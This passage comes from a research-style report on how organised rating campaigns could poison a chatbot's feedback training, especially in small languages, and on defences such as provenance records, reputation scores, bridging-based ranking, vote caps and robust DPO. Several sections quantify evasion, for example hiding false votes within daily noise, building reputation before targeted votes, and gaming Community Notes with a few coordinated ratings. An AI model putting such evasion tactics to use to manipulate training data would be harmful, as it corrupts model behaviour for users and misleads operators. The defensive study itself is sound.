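An operator could also keep an old version of its model running in a small share of conversations. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other models' contests and subtracted it from each model's own results, which cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. If Korean users also became harsher towards the old version, the new version would be less likely to be the cause. If only the ratings on one border dispute moved, a campaign or a news story about that border would be a better explanation.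 The old version would need votes in the same language, because the drift differs between languages, and a small language may not supply enough.

### Why most flagged raters may be innocent

Even an accurate detector will flag many honest people if campaigners are rare. Suppose 200 campaigners are hidden among 10,000 raters, and a detector catches 90% of campaigners while wrongly flagging 2% of honest raters. It flags 180 campaigners and 196 of the 9,800 honest raters, so slightly more than half of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. The general formula for the chance that a flagged rater is a campaigner is:

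tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the campaigners' share of all raters, t is the share of campaigners the detector catches, and f is the share of honest raters it wrongly flags. The table shows the same detector applied to the same 200 people in a larger crowd.

| | 10,000 raters | 1 million raters |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Honest raters flagged | 196 | 19,996 |
| Chance that a flagged rater is a campaigner | 48% | 0.9% |

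The detector's rate of false flags would have to fall from 2% to about 0.02% for it to do as well among a million raters as among 10,000.

A second test can help if it depends on different evidence. If it also caught 90% of campaigners and flagged 2% of honest raters, and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 162 campaigners and four honest raters out of the original 10,000 would fail both. But the signs of coordination tend to share innocent causes. An earthquake, for example, produces a burst of feedback, new accounts and similar prompts together. If half of the honest raters who failed the first test also failed the second, 98 honest raters would fail both.

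A campaign is easier to detect within one language because its members make up a larger share of the raters there. Suppose a chatbot has a million raters, 10,000 of whom use the targeted language. Without a campaign, the detector would flag about 20,000 people overall, and that figure would typically vary by about 140 through chance alone. The campaign adds 176 flags, which is barely noticeable. Within the targeted language, the detector would normally flag about 200 people, give or take 14. With the campaign it flags 376, which is clearly unusual.

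This is better at detecting a campaign than at identifying the people in it. More than half of the people flagged in that language are still honest, and an operator that searched 100 such languages with the same detector would still flag about 20,000 honest people in total. But the operator would know which languages to examine more closely.

The calculation also assumes the operator knows the normal rate of false flags in that language. If a holiday or a local scandal raised the rate from 2% to 3.8%, honest users alone would produce about 380 flags.

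### Small languages have uncertain baselines

Operators have little data on what is normal for a small language. Suppose users reject 20% of answers on average. With 10,000 ratings a day, the observed share will usually vary by chance between 19.2% and 20.8%. With 100 ratings a day, the range is 12% to 28%.

A group could hide false rejections within that range. In a small language with 100 honest ratings a day, it could add about 11 before the share of rejections passed 28%, or about a tenth of that day's ratings. In a language with 10,000 honest ratings a day, it could add about 100 before the share passed 20.8%, or about 1% of the ratings. The group could therefore place 200 false votes in the small language in less than three weeks without any single day looking abnormal. The operator could reduce the noise by adding up the votes over a month, but it would then find out later, and honest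 raters' standards could change in the meantime. If it set its alarm lower, it would get more false alarms. Even with the alarm at the top of the usual range, chance would set it off about once a day across 50 languages.

Languages with many speakers can run into the same shortage. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) uses anomaly detection, which flags data that depart from a statistical model of normal behaviour, to find dissatisfied ChatGPT users. Polish and Spanish were among the largest groups in its data after English, and the researchers collected Japanese conversations themselves. They still had too few examples in any of the three languages to train the detector, so they could only test the method in them. Organised campaigns would be rarer than dissatisfaction, which is common, so training examples would be harder to find.

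Borrowing a baseline from a larger or related language is risky, as Korean and Japanese show. The likelihood-ratio test that Huang and colleagues proposed for Arena has the same weakness because it needs a good estimate of how honest visitors vote.

### When sincere people agree

None of this helps much if the raters are sincere. Suppose 500 of the 9,800 honest raters share the campaigners' view of a border dispute and vote the same way. A detector that relies on voting patterns may flag 90% of them too. It would then flag 180 of the 200 campaigners, 450 sincere people who agree with them, and 186 of the other honest raters. Removing everyone it flagged would remove most of one side of an honest disagreement.

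National publics do disagree in this way, and models already answer some of the disputed questions differently in different languages. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini how far they agreed with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine, on subjects including claims to Crimea. Ten statements were pro-Russian and ten were pro-Ukrainian. Each model judged every statement ten times in each of 112 languages. The balance is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. It ranges from −100 to 100, and a negative number means more agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements.

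The balance favoured Ukraine in every language, but much more strongly in some than in others. It was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. The differences partly matched public opinion. Across 35 countries, the balance in a country's official languages correlated at 0.57 with the share of people who viewed Russia favourably.

Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the models' training text, but does not trace any of it. Ordinary writing by people with different views could produce the same pattern. Poor comprehension could also contribute, since a model that barely understands a statement may neither accept nor reject it firmly, which would move the balance towards zero. The balance was closest to zero, at −27, in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

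Other studies differ on how much a model's answers depend on the language of the prompt. Political scientists Walker and Timoneda found GPT's answers more conservative in Polish, more liberal in Swedish and more favourable to independence in Catalan, according to the Notes from Poland article *ChatGPT more conservative in Polish finds academic study* (2025). But *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), which tested four models in English, Chinese, Russian and French, found that switching languages had little effect on which country the models favoured.

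A model's origin can also affect its answers. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) covers four East Asian disputes, including the one over the islands that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. On multiple-choice questions, the Korean model consistently favored Korea's position, while the others did not strongly or consistently favor any side.

A difference between languages is therefore weak evidence of poisoning, because it may have existed before anyone rated an answer. A change between two versions of the same model is more informative, but honest votes could still have caused it. If Korean users sincerely prefer the answer that gives the islands to Korea, and Japanese users prefer the one that gives them to Japan, the feedback in each language will look one-sided even though nobody organised it.

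### Protest and silencing

Some organised feedback deserves a response. *Lost in Translation*, by the translation company Ciklopea, gives examples of AI-written text that mixes related languages, including a Croatian sentence with one word in Cyrillic script. Croatian is written in the Latin alphabet, so any number of Croatian speakers would be right to reject that sentence and would have good reason to encourage others to do so. One thumbs-down may go unnoticed among millions of votes, and organising may be the only way a small community can get a company's attention.

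*Constraining Participation* (2024) criticises feedback features for limiting what the public can contribute. It argues that companies should go beyond fitting answers to particular users' preferences and support a sustained discussion of what language models are for. On this view, users who vote en masse may be clumsily trying to start a discussion that the thumbs-down button does not allow.

The company's article also repeats what it calls a popular story, that GPT "stopped speaking Croatian" because Croatian users had voted down too many of its answers. The article names no source, and the story is unconfirmed. The mechanism is conceivable, since the answers that replace the rejected ones could be in another language. Even if the story is true, the users were not running a campaign, and their honest dissatisfaction backfired.

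The case against organised feedback is that the organisers may not speak for the community whose language they use. Suppose only 50 of a language's 10,000 raters would normally vote on answers about a religious minority. If 200 others responded to a call to vote, they could outvote the 50 by four to one, even though most raters had not voted. The 50 may include most of the raters who belong to that minority. In Vietnam, the network that filed mass complaints on Facebook targeted other people in its own country, and on Croatian Wikipedia the group in control drove out many Croatian editors.

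A large organised complaint is good evidence that something has upset people, but poor evidence of how many speakers agree, because the organisers chose whom to recruit. It also doesn't settle whether the model's answer was wrong. The operator should investigate the complaint, but can do so without counting each vote as an independent judgement. Anyone who reads the language can confirm that an answer mixes two alphabets, but if the answer says that an island belongs to the neighbouring country, the operator can't work out what it should say from the number of complaints.

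### Judging what raters do

An operator can avoid some of these disputes by regulating conduct rather than opinions. It could prohibit running several accounts, automating votes, buying votes or lying about one's location. These rules can apply equally to people who think Crimea is Russian and people who think it is Ukrainian. The operator could also first show investigators the times, accounts and repeated prompts without revealing which answers the raters preferred, so that investigators don't treat the side they dislike more harshly. This would not work for all the evidence, since a contrived prompt usually reveals its subject. Identity checks can help enforce the conduct rules, but they have drawbacks.

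Whether an answer is accurate is a separate question from whether the votes for it were honest. If a thousand people vote honestly for a false claim, an operator could decline to train on it without banning anyone or calling them manipulators. A group with fake accounts may also be right that the model gets a local custom wrong, and the operator could then discard the votes and still correct the answer.

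For disputes with no agreed answer, an operator can test whether a new version of its model still presents the rival claims. *Same question, different history* (2026) describes such a test for 21 disputes over who deserves credit for an achievement. It measures how often a model presents one claim as settled fact and omits the others, in twelve languages. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models about the Aegean islands in both Turkish and Greek. An operator that ran such tests before and after each update could see if one side's account was disappearing in one language, even if it could not prove that anyone had organised the votes.

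Rules about conduct leave a gap, because people who answer a call to vote break none of them if they vote sincerely, once each, and from their own accounts. Operators then have to decide how much influence a large, self-selected group should have, and they can't use a detector to settle that.

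## Does it help to know who the raters are?

Knowing who the raters are helps most against one person with many accounts, and least against many real people who agree to vote the same way. It can also help an operator compare its users' votes with those of recruited speakers, and remove a group's votes after an attack. The evidence comes from a small test on a deployed chatbot's conversations, from laboratory experiments, and from identity systems designed for other purposes. None of it tests records of who the raters are against an organised campaign on a large language model.

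### What a provenance record contains

Rater provenance is a record of who gave a rating and how the operator recruited, verified and located them. For a thumbs-down on an answer in Danish, the record might show that the account belongs to an ordinary user rather than a paid tester, is three years old, has a confirmed phone number, usually connects from Denmark, and has rated 40 other answers in Danish and English.

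The operator should also record the model version and the screen where the person voted. Without the version, the operator can't tell whether a run of complaints followed an update. The screen matters because a thumbs-down on one answer means something different from a choice between two.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents a public dataset that links the ratings of 1,500 people born in 75 countries to pseudonymous profiles, which include country of birth, country of residence and religion. The participants rated answers from 21 models, and the country data allowed the researchers to rank the models for each region as well as overall. One Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those from Africa. But rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied considerably, so a regional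 difference can arise by chance.

All of PRISM's participants used English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, in which 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers. An operator that occasionally showed many users the same answers could more easily find accounts that vote alike.

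### Limiting each person to one account

A common check is to ask for a phone number. X requires a unique number from each contributor to Community Notes, its system for adding users' notes to posts, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024). A well-funded group can still buy numbers.

Theory suggests that an operator can't solve the problem just by studying how accounts behave. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) reviews the main results. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can rule out Sybil accounts except under unrealistic assumptions. Cheng and Friedman proved that Sybil accounts can always manipulate a reputation system that treats all accounts alike. An attacker can copy a whole network of users who approve of one another, and the copy will have the same pattern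 of approval as the original. Some systems that start from trusted accounts can resist this, but an operator would then need speakers it already trusts in every language.

Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real person. An issuer, such as a government, would give each eligible person at most one. The holder would have a different pseudonym at each service, and neither the issuer nor the services could link these pseudonyms. A chatbot operator could then allow one rating account per credential, and ban someone without learning their name if they broke its rules.

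Existing systems come close to this. World, which scans people's irises, has verified about 18 million people, according to *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026). Idena tested its members to confirm that they were human, but some rented their accounts to others. A credential proves that a person obtained it, but not that the same person chose how to vote.

Porcelli's own design would use the digital identity wallets that European Union members must offer by December 2026. A person's wallet would prove to an issuer that the person holds a state identity. The issuer would then sign a limited number of tokens without seeing them, and the person would spend one to open a session on a website. The website would learn which issuer had vouched for the visitor and nothing else. If issuer i grants kᵢ tokens in a given period, the number of separate visitors that one person can appear to be on a site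 is at most:

N ≤ Σ kᵢ

The limit is the sum across every issuer the site accepts, so three issuers that grant ten tokens each would let one person appear as up to 30 visitors. This limit holds only if each person has one pseudonym per issuer. Current wallet specifications let people hold several pseudonyms and delete old ones, so someone could use a new one to collect more tokens.

### Judging users instead of single messages

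If an operator can tell which contributions came from the same person, it can judge them together. Ju, Xu and colleagues tested this at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They trained a program to recognise offensive messages while some users mislabelled them on purpose. The messages were real but the users were simulated. Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user, and half of the users were "trolls". Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

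To find the false labels, the researchers trained models on part of the data and had them predict the labels in the rest. One filter removed each message whose label contradicted the prediction. Another removed all of a user's messages if too many of their labels contradicted the predictions. A combined filter removed the worst users and then the suspicious messages from everyone else. The table gives the program's error rate after each kind of filtering. The "gaslight" trolls posted only subtly offensive messages and always labelled them as safe.

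| What the filter removed | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users, then messages | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Exactly the false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that methods that consider the user work best. Against ordinary trolls, the combined filter did work best, but removing users entirely did worse than judging messages one at a time, partly because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels.

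The gaslight trolls are the closest match to a campaign on a neglected subject. Against them, all three filters gave worse results than no filter. The researchers suspect this was partly because the training data had no correctly labelled messages of the same kind. An operator would have the same problem if only campaigners voted on a little-known local dispute.

Ju and colleagues also used 527 messages from 81 conversations with Meta's public chatbot, BlenderBot 3. They scored each message with a weighted average:

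score = αf + (1 − α)g

Here f is how trustworthy the message looks by itself, g is the average for the user's other messages, and α sets the balance between them. With α at 0.5, a message with an f of 0.5 scores 0.7 if the user's other messages average 0.9, but 0.3 if they average 0.1. This method identified bad messages more accurately than judging each one separately. The evidence comes from a deployed system, but it concerns what people typed in English, not how they voted. The researchers also measured trustworthiness with an offensive-language detector, which would not flag a polite user who approved a false claim about a border.

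### Reputation scores for raters

Newer methods estimate the reliability of people who compare answers. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) start with a guess about which answers are better and use it to estimate how often each rater is right. They then use those estimates to improve the guess, and repeat both steps until the results settle. Training gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. With Direct Preference Optimization on one dataset, this raised a Llama model's win rate on a hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%, but a Qwen model's rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The data came from hired annotators and involved no organised attack.

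In the dataset with 227 raters, the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had judged too few answers for a stable estimate. A similar method would put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites work by Friedman and Resnick showing that when new identities are easy to create, a community has to distrust newcomers, which is inefficient. When a chatbot has just launched in a small language, almost every rater is a newcomer.

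Reliability scores also depend on the majority being right. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, showed what happens otherwise, in simulations that did not involve language models. They gave each rater a trust value t, and learned it together with a score r for each option:

probability that the rater prefers A to B = σ(t(r(A) − r(B)))

A rater whose trust score, t, is near zero has little influence, and a negative t reverses the rater's votes. With three reliable raters and one who always favoured the worse option, the method learned the right scores in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three hostile ones, it failed in all 200 because it gave the attackers positive trust scores and reversed the honest rater's votes. If 200 campaigners outnumber the honest raters on some subject, using a trust score based on that subject could be worse than using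 none.

If an operator bases the score on votes about many subjects, a campaigner could build a reputation on ordinary questions and use it on a political one. A campaigner who casts 95 honest votes about recipes and grammar, then five false ones about a border, has a record that is 95% accurate. In the simplest form of reliability weighting, a vote from someone who is right with probability q multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by q/(1 − q). The campaigner's vote multiplies them by 19, while a vote from a newcomer with an estimated accuracy of 60% multiplies them by 1.5. It would take eight such newcomers to outvote the campaigner.

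Hosseini and colleagues also simulated part-time attackers, who reversed a quarter or half of their votes at random. With three reliable raters present, the method still learned the right scores, but the trust it assigned to the attacker was near zero or slightly positive. Someone who saved all their false votes for one subject would be harder to catch. Separate reputations for each subject would help if people voted often enough on each one, which is unlikely in a small language.

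Raters' consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring annotators' inconsistency to judge whether their ratings express real preferences, but a campaigner who follows instructions could easily be more consistent than an honest user who is still undecided.

### Comparing users with a recruited panel

An operator can avoid relying on its users' reputations by asking other people the same question. Zhang and colleagues hired annotators through a data-labelling company for $28 to $90 an hour, trained them, tested their attention and had people check the reasons the annotators gave for their choices. Volunteers for a campaign could not simply join in after hearing about the project.

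Suppose 80% of a chatbot's Danish users prefer a new account of a historical dispute, but only 30 of 100 recruited Danish speakers do. The panel's margin of error is about nine percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap, and the operator has good reason to keep those votes out of training until it understands them. With a panel of 100, a gap of only ten points would be weak evidence of a real difference. A large company can afford such panels. PRISM paid its 1,500 participants £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, or about £15,750 in total.

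A large gap between users' and a panel's preferences still doesn't prove that anyone organised the users' votes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people preferred answers that agreed more with the user. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer had a 23.4-point advantage among Chatbot Arena's open voters but a 2.3-point disadvantage among Community Alignment's recruited annotators. The researchers point out that the two projects asked different people, showed them different examples and requested different judgements. An operator should therefore show its panel the same answers as its users, on the same screen.

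The choice of panel also affects whom the chosen model suits. In Kirk and colleagues' American data, models chosen by panels of 100 white people suited the population as a whole at least as well as models chosen by representative panels, but left non-white people worse off. In a small language, the few available annotators may also know each other, as the administrators who took over Croatian Wikipedia did.

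### Removing one group's votes

Provenance records are most clearly useful after an attack. Suppose a model repeats a false claim, and its operator finds that 200 accounts used the same contrived prompt. If the operator has recorded every account's votes and which model versions those votes helped to train, it can tell which votes to leave out when it retrains and which earlier version to start from. As a control, it could also retrain without the votes of 200 randomly chosen accounts in the same language. If the false claim disappears only when the suspicious accounts' votes are removed, those votes probably caused it.

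Retraining a reward model to check every suspicion would take a lot of compute. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate how individual pieces of feedback affect a reward model using less compute. They used it to detect common biases among raters but did not test it on a coordinated group. An operator could use such estimates to decide which accounts to investigate first.

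Removing the votes may not remove all their effects. If the operator has reused the poisoned model's answers as training examples, as OpenAI did with answers that mentioned goblins, it has to find those answers too.

### Real speakers and misleading locations

None of these identity checks stops people who vote once each from their own long-standing accounts. The forum members who voted obscenities into Turkish Facebook would probably have passed most of the checks. Adler and colleagues mention a similar prank, in which people voted a joke about Hitler to the top of a poll to name a new Mountain Dew flavour. They argue that personhood credentials could reduce the influence of such communities. This is true if each prankster uses several identities, but a large enough crowd would win with one vote per person.

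Location is a weak guide to who belongs to a language community. A Danish speaker in Canada may know more about a Danish custom than a foreign student in Copenhagen. PRISM helps by recording birthplace and residence separately, but an operator that sees only a network address can't tell the two apart.

Location records can expose some impostors. In November 2025, X began to show the country where it believed each account was based. Axios (2025) reported that several accounts claiming to belong to women who supported Donald Trump were based in Thailand. Michigan Public (2025) described an account that seemed to belong to a British citizen writing about Scottish independence, but its user had connected through the Iranian version of the Android app. The researcher Darren Linvill already suspected that Iran's government controlled the account, and he saw the new data as additional evidence about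 such accounts. Checking accounts already under suspicion is a more realistic use of the data than sorting millions of voters.

Some of the labels were also wrong. Fortune (2025) noted that X placed the American author Hank Green in Japan, and that travel or a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, could cause such errors. According to Social Media Today, X's head of product said the country of creation was wrong for some old accounts.

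Selecting raters by location can pick out the wrong people, as in Iran. The country has blocked X since 2009, so most Iranians use a VPN and appear to be elsewhere. RFE/RL's *New X Feature Exposes Who In Iran Is Bypassing State For Unblocked Internet* explains that X's location feature revealed accounts with special SIM cards, which give a select few unrestricted access. If an AI operator whose service was also blocked counted only Persian votes from inside Iran, it would mostly hear from those few.

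### When checks drive away honest raters

Human Rights Watch (2025) warned that X's location labels could endanger people whose safety depends on anonymity. Users could show a region instead of a country, but there appeared to be no way to hide their location completely. A chatbot operator does not need to publish its raters' locations, which removes much of this danger, but a hacker could still steal the records or a government could demand them.

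Fear can distort the feedback even if the records never leak. Adler and colleagues point out that people may worry about being identified even when a credential does not reveal who they are. Suppose 300 honest users reject a government's account of a massacre, 100 honest users accept it, and the government adds 250 fake accounts. The critics' share of the votes falls from 75% to 46%. The operator then adds an identity check that blocks every fake account but also scares away 250 critics and ten supporters. Only 50 critics and 90 supporters remain, so the critics' share falls further, to 36%, and the feedback is less representative than it was with the fake votes.

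Making verification optional doesn't fully solve this. If unverified votes count for less, people with good reason to stay anonymous lose influence. Some people can't verify themselves, since about 850 million worldwide have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to its critics.

### Pseudonyms and short retention

Pseudonymous credentials reduce the danger, but each version limits how well the operator can track raters. Porcelli's tokens prevent a website from connecting two visits by the same person. If raters used them without logging in, the operator could not build reliability scores, ban a repeat offender or later find all of one person's votes. Porcelli's ideal version replaces the tokens with a pseudonym for each site, but the pseudonym changes after a set period, so a rater's reputation or ban would expire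 with it.

The persistent pseudonyms that Adler and colleagues propose would preserve a rater's history, which can be revealing, particularly when it includes conversations about the rater's village, job or religion. Kirk and colleagues used pseudonyms, checked PRISM for personal details and prohibited its users from identifying participants, but they acknowledge that privacy risks remain.

In the version of Porcelli's system that could be built now, a government that ran the issuer, or obtained its records, could see who had collected tokens and how often, but it could not tell from the tokens where people had spent them. That may be enough protection in a democracy, but not in a country where collecting tokens for a foreign chatbot is itself suspicious.

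Operators can also delete records early. Suppose a company deletes all account identifiers after 30 days and keeps only each rater's country and the month they joined. Six months later, it learns that 200 of the 2,000 people who joined in one month were campaigners. To remove the campaigners' votes, it would have to remove the votes of everyone who joined that month, including 1,800 honest raters.

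As a compromise, the operator could delete phone numbers and exact locations quickly but keep a random account number with each vote for as long as the vote remains in the training data. It could then still remove a group's votes if it recognised the group from how its members voted. It could no longer check where they had connected from or whether they had shared a phone number, so it would have to identify any Sybil accounts before deleting those details.

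## Which aggregation and training methods limit the damage?

Capping each account's votes works well against a few people who vote heavily. Asking a random sample of users to rate answers helps more against a crowd that has answered a call to vote. Training methods that tolerate false labels offer less protection, because many assume that the errors are random. If most speakers of a language sincerely believe a false claim, no way of counting their votes will remove it.

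All these methods are meant to work even when some attackers go undetected. The evidence comes from X's Community Notes, a deployed system that ranks fact-checking notes, and from simulations, mathematical proofs and small experiments. None of it comes from testing the defences on a deployed language model during an organised campaign.

### Caps on each account

Suppose ten campaigners each vote 40 times for a false description of a border dispute, and 100 honest users each vote once for a true one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the false description leads by 1.39 points. If the operator counts only one vote per account on each question, the false description keeps ten votes and trails by 2.30 points. Even a cap of five votes per account would leave it 0.69 points behind.

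If 400 real people cast those votes once each, the cap removes none of them and the lead stays at 1.39 points. The cap doesn't remove votes from 400 fake accounts either, but it forces the attacker to create 400 accounts instead of ten.

A cap on each account's total votes would also discard many honest votes, since a few very active voters can supply much of the feedback, as on Chatbot Arena. A cap on each account's votes about a single dispute would discard fewer honest votes, because few honest users vote on the same dispute 40 times. But the operator would then have to recognise when differently worded prompts concern the same dispute.

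### Influence that raters have to earn

A fixed cap gives a proven rater no more influence than a newcomer. The influence limiter, an algorithm from 2007 for recommender systems, instead lets raters earn influence. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe how it works. The system predicts what a particular user will think of an item, and records how much each new rating changes that prediction. When the user later rates the item, the system checks whether each change made the prediction more or less accurate, and adjusts the rater's credit. The limit on each rater is:

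largest harm on the next item = credit earned so far + c/n

Here n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to guard against, and c is the total harm it will tolerate from them. If c is 1 and n is 1,000, each new account can do at most 0.001 units of harm, so 1,000 of them can do at most one unit.

Honest newcomers also start with almost no influence, so the system discards some of what they know. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to the logarithm of n/c, and that any equally robust system must lose about as much in the worst case. If c is 1, designing the system to withstand a million fake accounts instead of 1,000 roughly doubles the loss. To withstand an unlimited number, it would have to ignore honest raters completely. In a small language, many people may rate only a few answers and stop before their votes count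 for much.

The limiter would need changes to work for a chatbot because it checks early ratings against a later rating of the same item, and usually only one person rates a chatbot's answer. The operator would need trusted reviewers to supply the later rating. The guarantee also covers only net harm across all items, so a campaigner's useful votes on other subjects can offset the harm they do on a border dispute.

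*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, a later theoretical paper, describes a system that limits the harm each malicious user can do while letting groups with incompatible tastes coexist. In that setting, users decide whom to deal with. But speakers who share one chatbot all get the same model, so it can't follow every group's preferences at once.

### How bridging-based ranking works

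Bridging-based ranking counts approval for more when it comes from people who usually disagree with each other. Community Notes uses it to decide which users' notes to publish under misleading posts. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the formula at its core:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The overall mean is μ, and i_u is how generous the rater is. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm learns from the ratings alone. i_n is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. To pass X's basic test for publication, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5.

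Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and left-leaning raters have an f_u of −0.5 and right-leaning ones 0.5. Ninety right-leaning raters call a note helpful and ten left-leaning raters call it unhelpful. The best fit solves two equations:

0.2 + i_n + 0.5 f_n = 1

0.2 + i_n − 0.5 f_n = 0

The solution is i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 1, so the note fails both parts of the test despite having 90% support. If both groups call the note helpful, i_n is 0.8 and f_n is 0, so the note passes.

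The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. A note that would eventually score 0.5 needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. The pull towards zero makes it harder for a handful of accounts to get a note published, but it also holds back good notes. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 unpublished notes that had failed only the helpfulness threshold, and found that a third would pass with enough further ratings of the same quality. Notes in languages with few raters would probably wait longest.

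An operator could use bridging to train only on preferences that hold across opposing groups, but it would need many people to rate the same claims before it could place those people on a scale. The published accounts of feedback training at OpenAI, Meta and Cursor don't mention bridging.

### When political opponents agree on a national claim

Suppose all the raters come from one country, whose left and right agree that a disputed island belongs to it. If both sides approve the claim, it scores 0.8 in the example above, with an f_n of zero. If a minority making up 5% of each side rejects it, the score falls only to 0.75. The method would therefore accept the claim as common ground. This is an inference from the formula, since none of the Community Notes studies described here measured how it treats such claims.

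The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, raises a similar concern in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), its advice on extending Meta's version of the system beyond the United States. The Board warns that prejudice against a minority could itself become the "bridge" between larger groups that otherwise disagree. South Asian organisations gave it some evidence that majority views dominate X's notes in India, though the Board says it is difficult to know how general the problem is.

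Using a single scale of viewpoints adds to the risk. An expert told the Board that the algorithm could learn a scale based on support for a football star if that explained the ratings better than politics did. Other experts said the algorithm could be redesigned to use several scales.

An operator could add raters from the neighbouring country, so that their rejection of the claim would count against it. But if they were a small share of the raters, the scale might still reflect domestic politics. They might also have to judge translations. The Board recommends delaying the system where Meta can't handle a country's mix of languages, and leaving out countries with a history of large disinformation networks.

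### Attacks on Community Notes

Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. Some "bad" raters tried to suppress helpful notes by rating them unhelpful. When about 12% of raters did this to every helpful note, the algorithm published none of them. When bad raters targeted only one side's notes, they had to be about 20% of all raters to suppress all of that side's helpful notes, and the other side's notes were hardly affected.

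The algorithm has a filter meant to exclude people whose ratings often contradict its final decisions. The filter stopped working once there were enough bad raters to change those decisions. The system was easier to attack when honest raters were polarised or mainly rated their own side's notes. In the worst conditions, 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. In the main test of targeted attacks, the algorithm published about 20% of the targeted side's notes with no bad raters, but only about 1% once bad raters made up more than a fifth of all raters. Such a drop could alert an operator that knew which side each note belonged to.

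Even with only honest raters, the algorithm generally left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished. However, the simulations did not include all of X's safeguards.

A group can also use bridging to publish a bad note by pretending to disagree on other subjects. In *Gaming Consensus*, researchers at Stanford and X (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tested the core formula offline on real data. Fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold. X has other safeguards that would make this harder, including a search for accounts that rate alike, a minimum number of helpful ratings from both sides, and a second calculation that leaves out the most active 0.1% of raters.

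X has since deployed another check in response to this research. It calculates a second score for a note from ratings that X requested from contributors, and blocks the note if this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings. Attackers can't control when X asks them to rate a note. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X asked a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts.

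Asking a random sample of users could similarly limit the influence of real people who answer a call to vote on a chatbot's answers. Suppose 400 campaigners are among 20,000 people who use the chatbot in one language. If all 400 vote on the border question and only 100 other users do, the campaigners cast 80% of the votes. If the operator instead asks 500 randomly chosen users, about ten of them, or 2%, will be campaigners. The campaign's influence would then roughly match its share of users, provided campaigners are not much more likely than others to reply. Sampling would not help if most of the 20,000 users believed the claim.

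Changes that make it harder to suppress notes can make it easier to promote them. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of five notes X has already published. The rule caps the weight of each rating and requires that the note still qualify after one more hostile rating. In offline tests, adding the rule to X's system reduced the share of targeted notes that a single established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%, but it raised the share that five accounts could get published from 4% to 17.7%. One likely reason for the increase is that the new rule requires fewer ratings. A chatbot operator would face a similar choice between letting a small group block true answers and letting it promote false ones.

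### Training losses that allow for false labels

Operators can also change the training formula itself. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, normally treats every recorded preference as correct. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a correction for data in which random mistakes have reversed a known fraction, ε, of the preferences. If L(A over B) is the ordinary loss for a record that A beat B, the new loss is:

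corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × L(A over B) − ε × L(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtracted term cancels the average effect of the reversed labels. Suppose 70% of the recorded votes favour A, and random mistakes reversed 10% of all votes. A model that could fit this question separately would learn a 70% preference for A under the ordinary loss. Under the corrected loss it would learn (0.7 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.2), or 75%. This is the true level of support, because reversing a random tenth of the votes reduces 75% to 70%.

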